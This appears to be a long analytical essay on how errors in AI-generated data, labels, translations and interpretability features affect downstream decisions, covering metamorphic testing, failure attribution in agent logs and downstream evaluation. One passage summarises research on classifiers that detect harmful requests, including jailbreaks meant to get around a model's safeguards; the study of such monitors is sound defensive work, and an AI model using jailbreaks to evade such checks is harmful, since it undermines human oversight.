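*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic errors, which consistently push the results one way. The table of 200 heart-attack trials shows why the difference matters. I use the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation for this table: equal weights, correct pooled ratios spread evenly from 0.7 to 1.1, and errors the size of the one in the headache trial.

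If *k* trials contain such an error and all the errors lower the ratio, the logarithm of the pooled ratio falls by

*k* × 0.71 / 200,

where 0.71 is the size of one error on the logarithmic scale. If each error is equally likely to raise or lower the ratio, most of them cancel out. The typical shift is then only about

0.8 × √*k* × 0.71 / 200.

The share of drugs that get the wrong decision is as follows:

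| Trials with an error | Scattered errors | Errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 3% | 17% |
| 200 | 9% | 50% |

With 20 errors, systematic errors flip nearly six times as many decisions as scattered ones. In the bottom right cell, the rule approves every drug, including the half it should reject. Adding trials helps only with scattered errors. If one trial in ten is wrong and the table grows to 2,000 trials, scattered errors flip about 0.9% of decisions, but systematic ones still flip 17%.

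Scattered errors cancel out less when the AI system labels individual patients. Suppose that 10% of patients on a drug and 12.5% of the others have a heart attack. The true risk ratio is 0.8, so the rule should approve the drug. If the system gets 15% of the labels wrong at random, it adds more false heart attacks than it misses real ones, because most patients did not have one. The recorded risks become 22% and 23.75%, the ratio rises to 0.93, and the rule rejects a useful drug. Random label errors tend to hide real differences, which is why the random labels in Baumann and colleagues' study missed 93% of the real differences.

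Systematic errors can create a false difference between groups with far fewer mistakes. Suppose the drug has no effect and both groups have a 12.5% risk of heart attack. Random errors leave the ratio at 1, so the rule correctly rejects the drug. But if the system misses one in five heart attacks among patients on the drug and makes no other mistakes, the recorded risk in that group falls to 10%, the ratio falls to 0.8, and the rule approves the drug. If the groups are the same size, nearly 99% of the labels are still correct.

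Yang and Wang (2026) made a similar comparison with simulated data in *Benchmark Illusion*. They generated records for 10,000 patients in which a new antibiotic raised the risk of a side effect, then estimated the drug's effect from three sets of faulty labels. The true effect was 1.0 on the scale they used.

| Errors in the labels | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
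| Mostly missed side effects in patients on the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed side effects in the comparison group | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labels gave the estimate closest to the truth. All three estimates were positive, so none of the three sets of errors would have changed the answer to a yes-or-no question about whether the drug raises the risk. A rule that restricted drugs with an effect above 0.5 would have led to the wrong decision only with the second set.

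Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. In a trial of a literacy programme, all eight sets of scores showed a significant benefit, although the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using human scores. In a study of Russian state television, the original finding was that news reports were more likely to credit officials with good economic news than to blame them for bad. Two of the eight models reversed this finding. One of them, Gemma-3-27B, had come closest to the human result in the literacy study, so how well a model matched the human result in one study was a poor guide to how well it would in the other. The original labels in the television study came from crowd workers, and the reversal alone doesn't prove that the models were wrong.

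Real models seem to make systematic errors. Baumann and colleagues found that, for several models and tasks, AI labels led to more wrong conclusions than labels with the same accuracy score but random errors. On one task, labels with an accuracy score of 93% had a 50% risk of leading to a wrong conclusion.

### AI data extraction in 2026

Most tests of AI data extraction count correct entries. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* (Lloyd, Del Sol Calderon and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,075 entries that a Claude model had extracted and found 92.8% correct. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) found that three models were precise but left out a lot of information. Neither result measures how often a conclusion would change, which depends on which information is wrong or missing.

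Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, measured both. They used six openly available models to extract data from 90 papers on intercropping, in which farmers grow two crops in the same field. An earlier meta-analysis had tested whether pairs of crops use land more efficiently when their growing seasons overlap less. The human-extracted data for these papers indicated that they do, with an estimated effect of 0.290 (95% confidence interval 0.166 to 0.413).

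The AI-extracted data was poor, with a best average score of 0.577 out of 1 on a measure that penalises wrong, invented and missing entries. Even so, with a single direct prompt, all six models' data gave a positive effect, and five of the six effects were significant. The sixth model's estimate, 0.295, was the closest to the human result, but its confidence interval included zero. Someone who checked only whether each effect was significant would have rejected the most accurate estimate and accepted the other five.

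The true effect here was well above zero, and a result closer to the threshold would probably have changed more often. More elaborate set-ups, with models working in stages or as a team of agents, did not reliably improve the data or the final estimate.

Evidence from medicine is harder to interpret. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao et al. (2025) reported that their AI system extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people. When they used it to redo an issue of Cochrane reviews, two reviews gained a significant result and one lost it, according to a revised version of the paper. But the system also found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original reviewers' 64, and people checked its output, so we can't infer much from these changes about the effect of extraction errors.

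### What an unchanged conclusion is worth

Suppose a second team extracts the data for a meta-analysis again, this time perfectly, and reports only that its significance has not changed. Xu and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how reassuring that should be. Before the check, the chance that the original data contains an error is 66.8%. If errors change the significance 6.6% of the time, they leave it alone 93.4% of the time, while error-free data always gives the same answer. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an error after the check is

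(0.668 × 0.934) / (0.668 × 0.934 + 0.332) ≈ 0.65.

The check lowered the chance of an error from 67% to 65%. Even if errors changed the conclusion 31% of the time, close to the overall risk for the best language models, the chance would fall only to 58%. A stable conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the inputs are correct. It may be good evidence that any errors do not matter for this question, but they may matter for another.

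The second team could also correctly copy every number from a trial with fabricated results. Similarly, Hamilton and colleagues note that their study showed only that the original estimates seldom changed in a meaningful way, and did not show that the estimates were valid.

For the second premise, the copying errors give the most direct estimate of how often a faulty table changes a decision. Many of the tables contained several errors, so any single error is probably less likely to change one. Even if someone recognised every change in significance and traced it back to the data, this would reveal only about one in 15 faulty meta-analyses.

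## How a wrong decision is recognised and traced

The researchers who corrected published meta-analyses could see that a conclusion had changed because they could compare the original with the corrected version. Someone using the drug table has only one version, so they can't tell a mistaken "yes" from a correct one without checking it against an oracle.

Software testers call this the oracle problem. It is hardest for programs that people write because they do not know the answer, which Barr and colleagues, using Elaine Weyuker's term, call "non-testable programs". The approval rule is one of these, because it pools 200 trials to find out whether a drug works.

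### What can contradict a yes

Five kinds of oracle could contradict the rule's answer or the numbers behind it.

| Oracle | Example for the table of trials | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A known answer | People have already checked ten of the 200 trials by hand, and they compare the AI system's counts with theirs | Any error in the other 190 trials |
| A crash or type error | A count reads "n/a", and the program that calculates the ratio stops | 51 headaches instead of 17, because 51 is a valid number |
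| A second independent source | Another team extracts data from the same trials | A confusing page that misleads both teams in the same way |
| A relation between outputs | The AI system reads a trial report twice, the second time with the columns in reverse order, and the counts should match | A misunderstanding that produces the same wrong count both times |
| A later outcome | Doctors record heart attacks among patients who take the drug after its approval | The rejection of a drug that works |

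Most of these would expose a wrong count even if nobody used it to make a decision, which weakens the case for yes-or-no decisions. Decisions are most useful as a check when people can judge the yes-or-no answer more easily than the numbers behind it.

A second source helps only if its mistakes are independent. In an invented example, two AI systems each get 5% of the 800 counts wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about two of the same counts, and even then they may enter different numbers. But if half of each system's mistakes come from layouts that mislead both in the same way, they will agree on about 20 wrong counts. With three or more versions, a program can take a majority vote, but voting won't catch a mistake that most of them share. Shared mistakes may also explain why extraction by two people made no clear difference in the reviews of side effects.

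### Checking one output against another

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test a program without knowing any correct output. They started from a test that had apparently passed and used it to construct another, aimed at errors the first might have missed. The two tests are linked by a metamorphic relation, a rule that if two inputs are related in one way, their outputs must be related in another:

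*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

For example, a tester may not know the value of the exponential function at 0.3 or at −0.3, but the two values have to multiply to 1.

Swapping the drug group and the comparison group should change the risk ratio to 1 divided by its old value. In the headache trial with the wrong counts, the ratio goes from 0.87 to 1.15, as it should, so the program's arithmetic passes and the wrong counts go undetected. Testing the AI system that made the table requires running it twice, the second time with the columns reversed. If the system picks a column by its position on the page, its count will change from 51 to 17. The mismatch reveals a mistake but does not show which number is right.

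Relations can also link yes-or-no answers. For example, if the rule weights all trials equally, adding a trial with a ratio below 0.9 should never turn an approval into a rejection.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier research and tried 36 of them on three older models. One relation was that paraphrasing a text should not change a model's answer. In one test, GPT-4 judged whether one statement followed from another, and rewording the text changed its answer from "neutral" to "entailment". The models broke the relations in 18% of about 561,000 tests. Tests with human labels had missed some of these failures.

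The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. In other cases, the paraphrase had changed the meaning, or both answers were acceptable. A violation also doesn't show what caused it. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that a failed test of ordinary software leads a programmer to a particular place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's inconsistency may lie somewhere in its billions of parameters.

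### Mistakes that nobody follows up

Often only one of the two answers leads to an outcome that people can check. If the rule approves a drug, doctors can see what happens to the patients who take it, but if it rejects a drug that would have worked, nobody finds out. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person.

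Suppose 1,000 drugs go through the approval rule, half of them work, and errors in the tables cause 100 wrong decisions. Suppose also that follow-up identifies every approved drug that does not work.

| Effect of the errors | Drugs approved | Wrong approvals, which follow-up finds | Wrong rejections, which it never finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some drugs look better and others look worse | 500 | 50 | 50 |
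| Drugs look worse than they are | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| Drugs look better than they are | 600 | 100 | 0 |

If the errors make drugs look worse, all 400 drugs the rule approves will work, so nobody will have a reason to suspect the tables. But the rule will have rejected one in five of the drugs that would have helped patients.

One remedy is to check a random sample of the rejections. This would take little effort on a platform such as Cochrane Crowd, where someone can read a few of the rejected records, but a regulator can't approve rejected drugs at random to see what happens.

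Differences between decision-makers can sometimes help reveal wrong decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants an algorithm rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. Those mistakes were visible, but nobody could observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released. However, some judges were stricter than others, and cases were assigned to judges almost arbitrarily. The outcomes of people released by lenient judges therefore gave some indication of what would have happened if strict judges had released more. This comparison provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

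Where no such comparison exists, it may only be possible to set upper and lower limits on the number of wrong decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether borrowers had defaulted on loans that an officer had approved and an AI system would have refused, but there were no records for loans that an officer had refused and the system would have approved. Likewise, if a rule approved 60 previously rejected drugs after the tables were corrected, anywhere from none to all 60 might be useless.

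### The table, the rule or the question

Even when someone establishes that an approval was wrong, the table is only one possible source of the error. The program that applies the rule may have a bug. The question may also have been poorly chosen, because a drug can prevent heart attacks and still harm patients in other ways.

The simplest control is to run the rule on a table that people have checked. If the answer becomes right, the AI-written table was probably at fault. If it stays wrong, the rule or the question has a problem. Another control is to keep the AI-written table and replace the program with one that another programmer wrote independently.

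Swapping only one stage can mislead if both have faults. Suppose the AI system copies the wrong column in the headache trial, and the programmer also divides the risks the wrong way round. The table below shows the ratio and the decision for each combination, with the rule applied to this trial alone.

| | Program divides correctly | Program divides the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct counts | 1.78, reject | 0.56, approve |
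| Counts from the wrong column | 0.87, approve | 1.15, reject |

A program that should reject a drug may have two faults, one of them in its counts. With both faults present, the program rejects the drug, so nobody has a reason to investigate. If someone then corrects only the counts, the program approves the drug, and the correction appears to have caused the mistake. Testing all four combinations, with each fault either present or corrected, shows that there are two faults.

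Other faults cause a wrong decision only in combination. Suppose the correct pooled ratio is 0.96, the AI system's errors lower it to 0.92, and someone has typed the cut-off as 0.93 instead of 0.9. The rule approves the drug with both faults but rejects it with either one alone. Each fault therefore seems harmless when added to a system without faults, yet fully responsible when repairing it restores the right answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles such cases with the Shapley value, which averages each fault's effect over every possible order of adding the faults. Here, it assigns half the blame to each.

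Swapping the table and the program cannot show that the question was good, or reveal a risk that never appeared in the trials, such as the brain infection that natalizumab can cause.

Good records can make much of this tracing unnecessary. If the entry "51" links to its page, table and column, a reader can quickly see that the column counts people without headaches. Without such records, tracing can fail, as it did for at least one number in nearly half of the faulty meta-analyses of side effects.

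### One answer and 800 suspects

Even if the table is clearly at fault, a wrong decision does not show which of its 800 numbers is wrong. One yes-or-no result can divide the numbers into two groups, two results into four, and *k* results into 2ᵏ. Finding one wrong number among *n* therefore takes at least log₂ *n* results. For the drug table, log₂ 800 is about 9.6, so the minimum is ten.

One way to find the wrong number in ten runs is to replace half of the suspect numbers with checked ones and run the rule again. If the decision changes, the wrong number was in that half, and if not, it is in the other half. Each run halves the count of suspect numbers, from 800 to 400, then 200, and so on.

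Finding more errors takes more results. Two wrong numbers could be any of 319,600 pairs in the table, so identifying them takes at least 19 results. If any combination of the numbers could be wrong, identifying the wrong ones takes at least 800 results.

These minimums are also based on every result being equally likely to be yes or no. If only 3% of runs change the decision, each result provides about 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, and finding a single wrong number takes about 50 results. Pooling 200 trials makes these changes even rarer.

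Halving has a more basic drawback for this table. Anyone who already has verified numbers for half of the table can compare them with the AI system's numbers and see the mistake directly. The method makes more sense when testing takes much less work than inspecting the possible causes, as when a programmer wants to know which of 800 recent changes broke a program.

### Finding the faulty step in an AI system

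Many AI systems now work in a series of steps, often with several agents that plan, search the web or write code. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an error can move through such a system. An agent assumes that a setting is 40 without looking it up, uses 40 in a later calculation, and gives the user a wrong result. The user then points out that the configured value is 42. The mistake becomes visible at the end, but the step that needs fixing is the agent's earlier assumption.

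Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failures and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. At best, the models identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

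Later results are better. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled another 220 failures, with fuller records of what each agent received and produced. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on failures from the original collection. Jiang and colleagues used the same collection to test a method that starts from the user's complaint or, if there is none, from a description of the failure.

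| Study | Failures | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 | Short and long logs | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | Fuller logs | 30.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Short logs, about 9 steps | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Long logs, about 29 steps | 25–39% |
| Jiang and colleagues, November 2026 | Short logs, average of five models | 44% |
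| Jiang and colleagues, November 2026 | Long logs, average of five models | 27% |

Guessing at random among 29 steps would find the faulty one about 3% of the time. The recent models do much better than that, but they still miss most of the faulty steps in long logs. The fourth premise may not require finding the exact step, because identifying the responsible agent may be enough to show whether the table or the rule was at fault. Opus 5 identified the responsible agent in 67% of the short logs and 82% of the long ones.

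Good records matter here too. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the descriptions of the system, the share of steps found fell from 30% to 17%. Letting the method re-run parts of the system raised it to 33%, and withholding the correct answer to the task lowered it to 26%. All these tests started from a failure that somebody had already recognised.

More capable models alone may not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy at this task. Zheng and colleagues found that a small Qwen model identified the right step in at most 14% of the short logs, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations identified it in 48%. The activations therefore contained some useful information that was missing from the model's answers.

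Part of the difficulty is that the labels marking the faulty step can be uncertain. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the original failures and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Agents often make several attempts at a task, each with its own mistake, so there may be no single step that caused the failure.

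Ma and colleagues changed a step they suspected of causing a failure and ran the system again from that point. This confirmed or ruled out 30% to 60% of their suspicions, depending on the task. They also found that several different changes could each repair the same failure. *Tracing the Cascade* applies a similar test to scientific agents, which checks whether the answer would have been right without the false content at a given step.

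One re-run is not enough, because a language model may act differently each time. Re-running from an early, harmless step also gives the model another chance at every later step, so the early step can appear to matter when it does not. Shah's solution is to repeat the runs many times and attribute the error to the latest step where a fresh attempt still improves the result.

### Errors that gain authority

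Using a faulty artifact can also make its errors look more credible. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber argues that AI-made errors gain legitimacy as professionals reuse them, until people can no longer tell them from established knowledge. One of his examples is a set of AI-written personal finance articles from the news site CNET, which contained mathematical errors and also appeared on its sister site Bankrate. Another is a White House commission's 2025 health report, which cited sources that did not exist.

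People caught these errors, so the examples are better evidence that AI mistakes get into published work than that they stay there. Haber also cites a database that had listed 979 court cases involving AI fabrications by March 2026. Fabrications are easier to catch in court because the opposing side has a reason to check and anyone can look up whether a precedent exists. There is no opposing side to look for a wrong count in a table of trials. The database also doesn't count invented precedents that nobody noticed.

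Repeated findings can mislead when they aren't independent. Suppose a doctor thinks a drug is as likely to work as not, and any one review of the evidence is right 80% of the time. If six reviews independently go back to the trials and all conclude that the drug works, the chance that it does is more than 99.9%. If the other five copied their data from the first, the chance is still only 80%. Official decisions can give unreliable findings more authority, as happened when guideline writers based recommendations on evidence that included retracted trials.

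Copying also makes a second source less useful as an oracle. A team might check the AI-written table against a published review and find the same number in both, without realising that the review took its data from an earlier version of the table. The match would look like independent confirmation unless the team traced both numbers to the same entry.

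## What downstream tests have shown in machine learning

Tracing a wrong decision to its source is difficult, so machine learning researchers usually do something easier: they run a task many times with the output of different systems and compare the results. Some of these tests have exposed weaknesses that direct measures of quality had missed, but they seldom show which item was faulty.

### Scoring the artifact or the task

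Intrinsic evaluation scores the artifact, while extrinsic evaluation scores a task someone does with it. For the drug table, an intrinsic evaluation would count how many of the 800 numbers are correct. An extrinsic evaluation would count how often the approval rule gives the right decision across many such tables.

Machine translation has a long history of both. Since at least 1993, some researchers have given people translations and tested them with reading comprehension questions. Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, explain that most such methods lost out to simple quality ratings because people had to write all the questions and check all the answers. (Language models can now do much of that work.)

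The ratings made it possible to train automatic metrics, which score a translation by comparing it with the original text or with a human translation. They do this without anyone having to use the translation for a task.

### Translations that break a task

In 2022, Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, tested whether such scores predict what happens when a program uses the translation. They used three programs, all trained on English. A semantic parser turned questions about US flights into database queries, a question answerer picked out the words in a paragraph that answered a question, and a dialogue tracker recorded what a customer wanted, such as a type of restaurant. The test had four steps:

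1. Give the program the original English text, and keep the item only if the program gets it right.
2. Take a professional translation of the same text into another language, such as Chinese, and have a machine translate it back into English.
3. Give the machine's version to the program. A wrong answer counts as a breakdown.
4. Check whether the metric's score would have predicted the breakdown.

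The first step removes items that are too hard for the program even with perfect input, so any remaining failures should come from the translation.

In one example, the machine translated a Chinese question meaning "Is there any good Jamaican food in Cambridge?" as "Does Cambridge have a good meal in Jamaica?" This translation would lead a program to search for restaurants in Jamaica. A person would probably guess what the customer meant without much thought.

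Moghe and colleagues chose a cut-off for each metric, so that each translation counted as either good or bad, and compared these verdicts with the breakdowns. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Here *a* is the number of breakdowns the metric flagged, *b* the number of flagged translations that worked, *c* the number of breakdowns it missed, and *d* the number of unflagged translations that worked. A perfect metric scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

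| Metric | How it scores a translation | Flight queries | Paragraph questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Words shared with a human translation | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| chrF | Letter sequences shared with a human translation | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| BERTScore | Similarity to a human translation, according to a language model | 0.205 | 0.127 | 0.071 |
| COMET-DA | Trained on human ratings | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
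| COMET-MQM | Trained on ratings and experts' error lists | 0.132 | 0.027 | 0.204 |
| UniTE | Trained on human evaluations | 0.225 | 0.012 | 0.262 |
| COMET-QE-DA | Like COMET-DA, without a human translation | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| COMET-QE-MQM | Like COMET-MQM, without a human translation | 0.211 | 0.033 | 0.094 |
| UniTE-QE | Like UniTE, without a human translation | 0.155 | 0.032 | 0.192 |

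Moghe and colleagues call any correlation below 0.3 negligible. To see why, suppose that 30 of 100 translations cause a breakdown and a metric flags 30. Flagging 30 at random would catch about nine of the breakdowns. A metric with a correlation of 0.24, slightly above the best result for flight queries, would catch 14 and miss 16.

The metrics scored some faulty translations too high and some correct ones too low. One translation of a request to book a flight left out "United Airlines", yet COMET-DA scored it 0.51, far above the cut-off of −0.028. The same metric scored "Sunday afternoon from Miami to Cleveland" at −0.1, below the cut-off, although that translation was correct.

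The researchers then examined a sample of COMET-DA's mistakes by hand. Depending on the task, 49% to 73% of the translations it had wrongly flagged contained no error, and often just used different words from the human version. Others had real errors that did not affect the program's result. For instance, the dialogue tracker did not need the pleasantries that some translations left out, but it did need the name of the city, and "Lester" instead of "Leicester" gave it the wrong location.

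Their review also showed that the first step had not fully isolated the translation. The program itself caused 25% of the errors they annotated for flight queries, 20% for paragraph questions and 5% for dialogue. In one case, the original English said "nonstop" flights but the translation said "direct", which the parser did not recognise. This looks more like a mismatch between the translation and the parser than a translation error.

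### Translation tests since 2022

Translation systems and metrics have improved since then, but item-level results still show a similar gap. *MAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents in several languages, compared people's ratings of translated tasks with whether an agent solved them. Ratings of the translation's fluency and of how well it preserved meaning and formatting did not meaningfully predict success. The most informative rating was "answerability", for which raters had to consider what the text was for and judge whether the translation kept enough information for someone to solve the task.

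Other results appear to conflict with this. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) found that translation quality correlates strongly with performance on other tasks, with a median correlation above 0.80 for most metrics. For one model, Phi-4, the correlation between translation quality and reading comprehension across 115 languages was 0.936.

That study compared whole languages, though, and it measured how well a model handles each language, without feeding translations into the comprehension task. Averages can also correlate strongly when individual items barely do. Suppose that the quality score and the result for each sentence both depend slightly on how well the model knows the language, and that everything else is luck. If the correlation for single sentences is *ρ*, the correlation between averages over *n* sentences per language is

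*nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 0.1 and 100 sentences per language, this comes to 0.92. A metric could therefore be excellent for identifying which languages a model handles well, even if it is very poor at predicting which sentences will cause trouble.

A more recent study, *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), tested for specific errors. It used four models to translate 360 short English texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in each translation. If a translation calls an architect "her" in one sentence and "his" in the next, readers may count two people. Such mistakes can have serious consequences. News reports in 2023 described asylum applications that officials rejected after a translation turned "I" into "we".

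The table averages the results over the three languages.

| Translation model | Quality score | Correct counts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7 | 77.6% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 82.8 | 79.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.5 | 88.0% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 83.4 | 78.4% |

EuroLLM had the highest quality score but led readers to wrong counts nearly twice as often as Gemma. Some of those errors may reflect readers' assumptions, since some languages allow a masculine job title for a woman. The researchers had hoped to use language models as readers, but the models' counts changed with the wording of the prompt.

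In the same study, AI agents played a version of the strategy game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate before they move. Four of the seven players wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, and a model translated between them. Over 75 games, the researchers compared particular translation errors with the quality score and with the number of failed orders, a sign of poor coordination.

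| Error | Times it occurred | Correlation with quality score | Correlation with failed orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "here is the translation" or similar | 2,142 | −0.93 | 0.03 |
| Changing abbreviations, such as those for places on the map | 2,216 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| Turning "disarmament" into "armament" | 46 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Games with more unnecessary introductions had much lower quality scores but hardly more failed orders. Reversals of the meaning of "disarmament" were almost unrelated to the quality score, but games with more of them had somewhat more failed orders. These are correlations across whole games, so they do not show that a particular mistranslation caused a particular failure. The study also used only one quality metric.

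In German, players coordinated better with translation than without it, possibly because the translations into English were more formal. A downstream result can therefore improve because a translation departs from the original, so a better result alone doesn't show that the translation is more accurate.

### Features inside a language model

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have even less to check their work against. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these activations into a small number of features chosen from a large dictionary. One feature might be active when the text mentions living rooms. Researchers hope the features match the concepts the model uses.

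Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check autoencoders against, so researchers mostly judged them by intrinsic measures. These include how accurately the features rebuild the original activations, how few features that takes, and how easily someone can describe what each feature responds to. Newer designs scored better on some of these measures, but it was unclear whether they were more useful.

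In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this in which they tried to detect whether a user was asking a model for something harmful. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with new jailbreaks.

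The simple alternative to using autoencoder features was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is high enough. These probes were nearly perfect, even on the new data. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on similar examples but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give this research a lower priority.

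Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) covered many more tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collecting 113 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each set, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods, then chose again with autoencoder classifiers included. Under normal conditions, they chose an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 sets, but average performance on the final test fell slightly.

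The researchers expected autoencoders to help most when learning was difficult. They tested this with as few as two training examples, very uneven numbers of yes and no answers, labels that were wrong up to half the time, and test data that differed from the training data. The autoencoders gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

In one set of tests, the measured benefit of autoencoder features depended heavily on the comparison. Classifiers that used these features from only the last position in the text beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. Combining features from the whole text raised the figure to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods also had a good way to use the whole text.

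Examining individual features helped explain some failures. One feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected them almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" example ranks above a randomly chosen "no" example, so guessing gets 0.5. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. The feature responded mainly to the English phrase, even though its description had sounded right.

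Two of the researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, conclude in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that accurate reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. They would like autoencoders to be trained for downstream performance, but a test becomes less informative once developers train on it.

### Is one kind of task a fair test?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to DeepMind's interpretation. He argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly broke activations down into understandable concepts might not beat a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested a separate claim, that classifiers work better on new data when they rely on only a few concepts. He still thought the experiments were valuable.

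A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post made a similar point. If a question depends on many small concepts, a classifier limited to a few features would do badly however good those features were. The experiments also took activations from the same layer for every task, although the relevant concept might be clearer in another layer.

These objections weaken the conclusion that autoencoders fail to find a model's real concepts, but they do less to support using autoencoders to detect harmful requests, which a simpler method did better. One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that the team had also changed priorities because of other failed applications and known technical problems. Smith and colleagues admit they found it hard to decide how much any single downstream result should change their minds.

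In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. He ran some of them on artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how good each autoencoder really was.

One of the tests measures how well an autoencoder can remove a misleading association from a classifier, such as one between being a doctor and being male. At the test's usual setting, a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 that Chanin had trained. Scores on another test, which measures whether removing features affects only the intended concept, had almost no correlation with true quality. At some settings, scores on both tests fell as training went on. A test can therefore measure an effect on a task and still not reflect the quality of the artifact.

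The most reliable test was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, but even that did not separate similar autoencoders well. On the artificial data, the yes-or-no questions were so easy that almost every trained autoencoder scored above 99% accuracy, even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Market summaries judged by trades

Many real decisions, unlike the translation and interpretability tests, have no known answer. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (Huang, Wang and Chen, 2025) judged texts about the Taiwanese stock market by the trades readers made from them. Some texts were transcripts of journalists on financial news channels. GPT-4o wrote the others from news articles about either stocks with unusual trading activity or companies the journalists had mentioned.

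Three experienced investors and three language models picked stocks to buy or sell based only on the texts. They used morning texts to make predictions for the same day's close and closing reports to make predictions for the next day's opening. A purchase counted as correct if the price rose by more than 0.55%, and a sale if it fell by more than 0.50%. The table gives the average accuracy for each group.

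| Source of text | Models, morning | People, morning | Models, closing | People, closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 42.0% | 36.9% | 61.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o, active stocks | 45.2% | 45.8% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o, journalists' companies | 44.5% | 45.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |

Journalists' closing reports led to the best trades by models and the worst trades by people. If that pattern is real, whether journalists or GPT-4o wrote the better reports depends on who uses them.

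But the pattern may not be real. The 57.8% accuracy with closing reports about active stocks includes one investor who was right 75% of the time with those reports and 42% of the time with the journalists' reports. For each of the other two investors, accuracy with the two sources differed by less than two percentage points.

The number of trades is also small. People made about three or four per text, or roughly 80 to 120 per person for each source over the study's 30 days. If each trade were an independent coin toss, the margin of error for a difference between two sources with 100 trades each would be about 14 percentage points. But stocks often rise and fall together. If everything an investor picked on a given day moved the same way, each source would have only 30 independent results, and the margin would be about 25 points.

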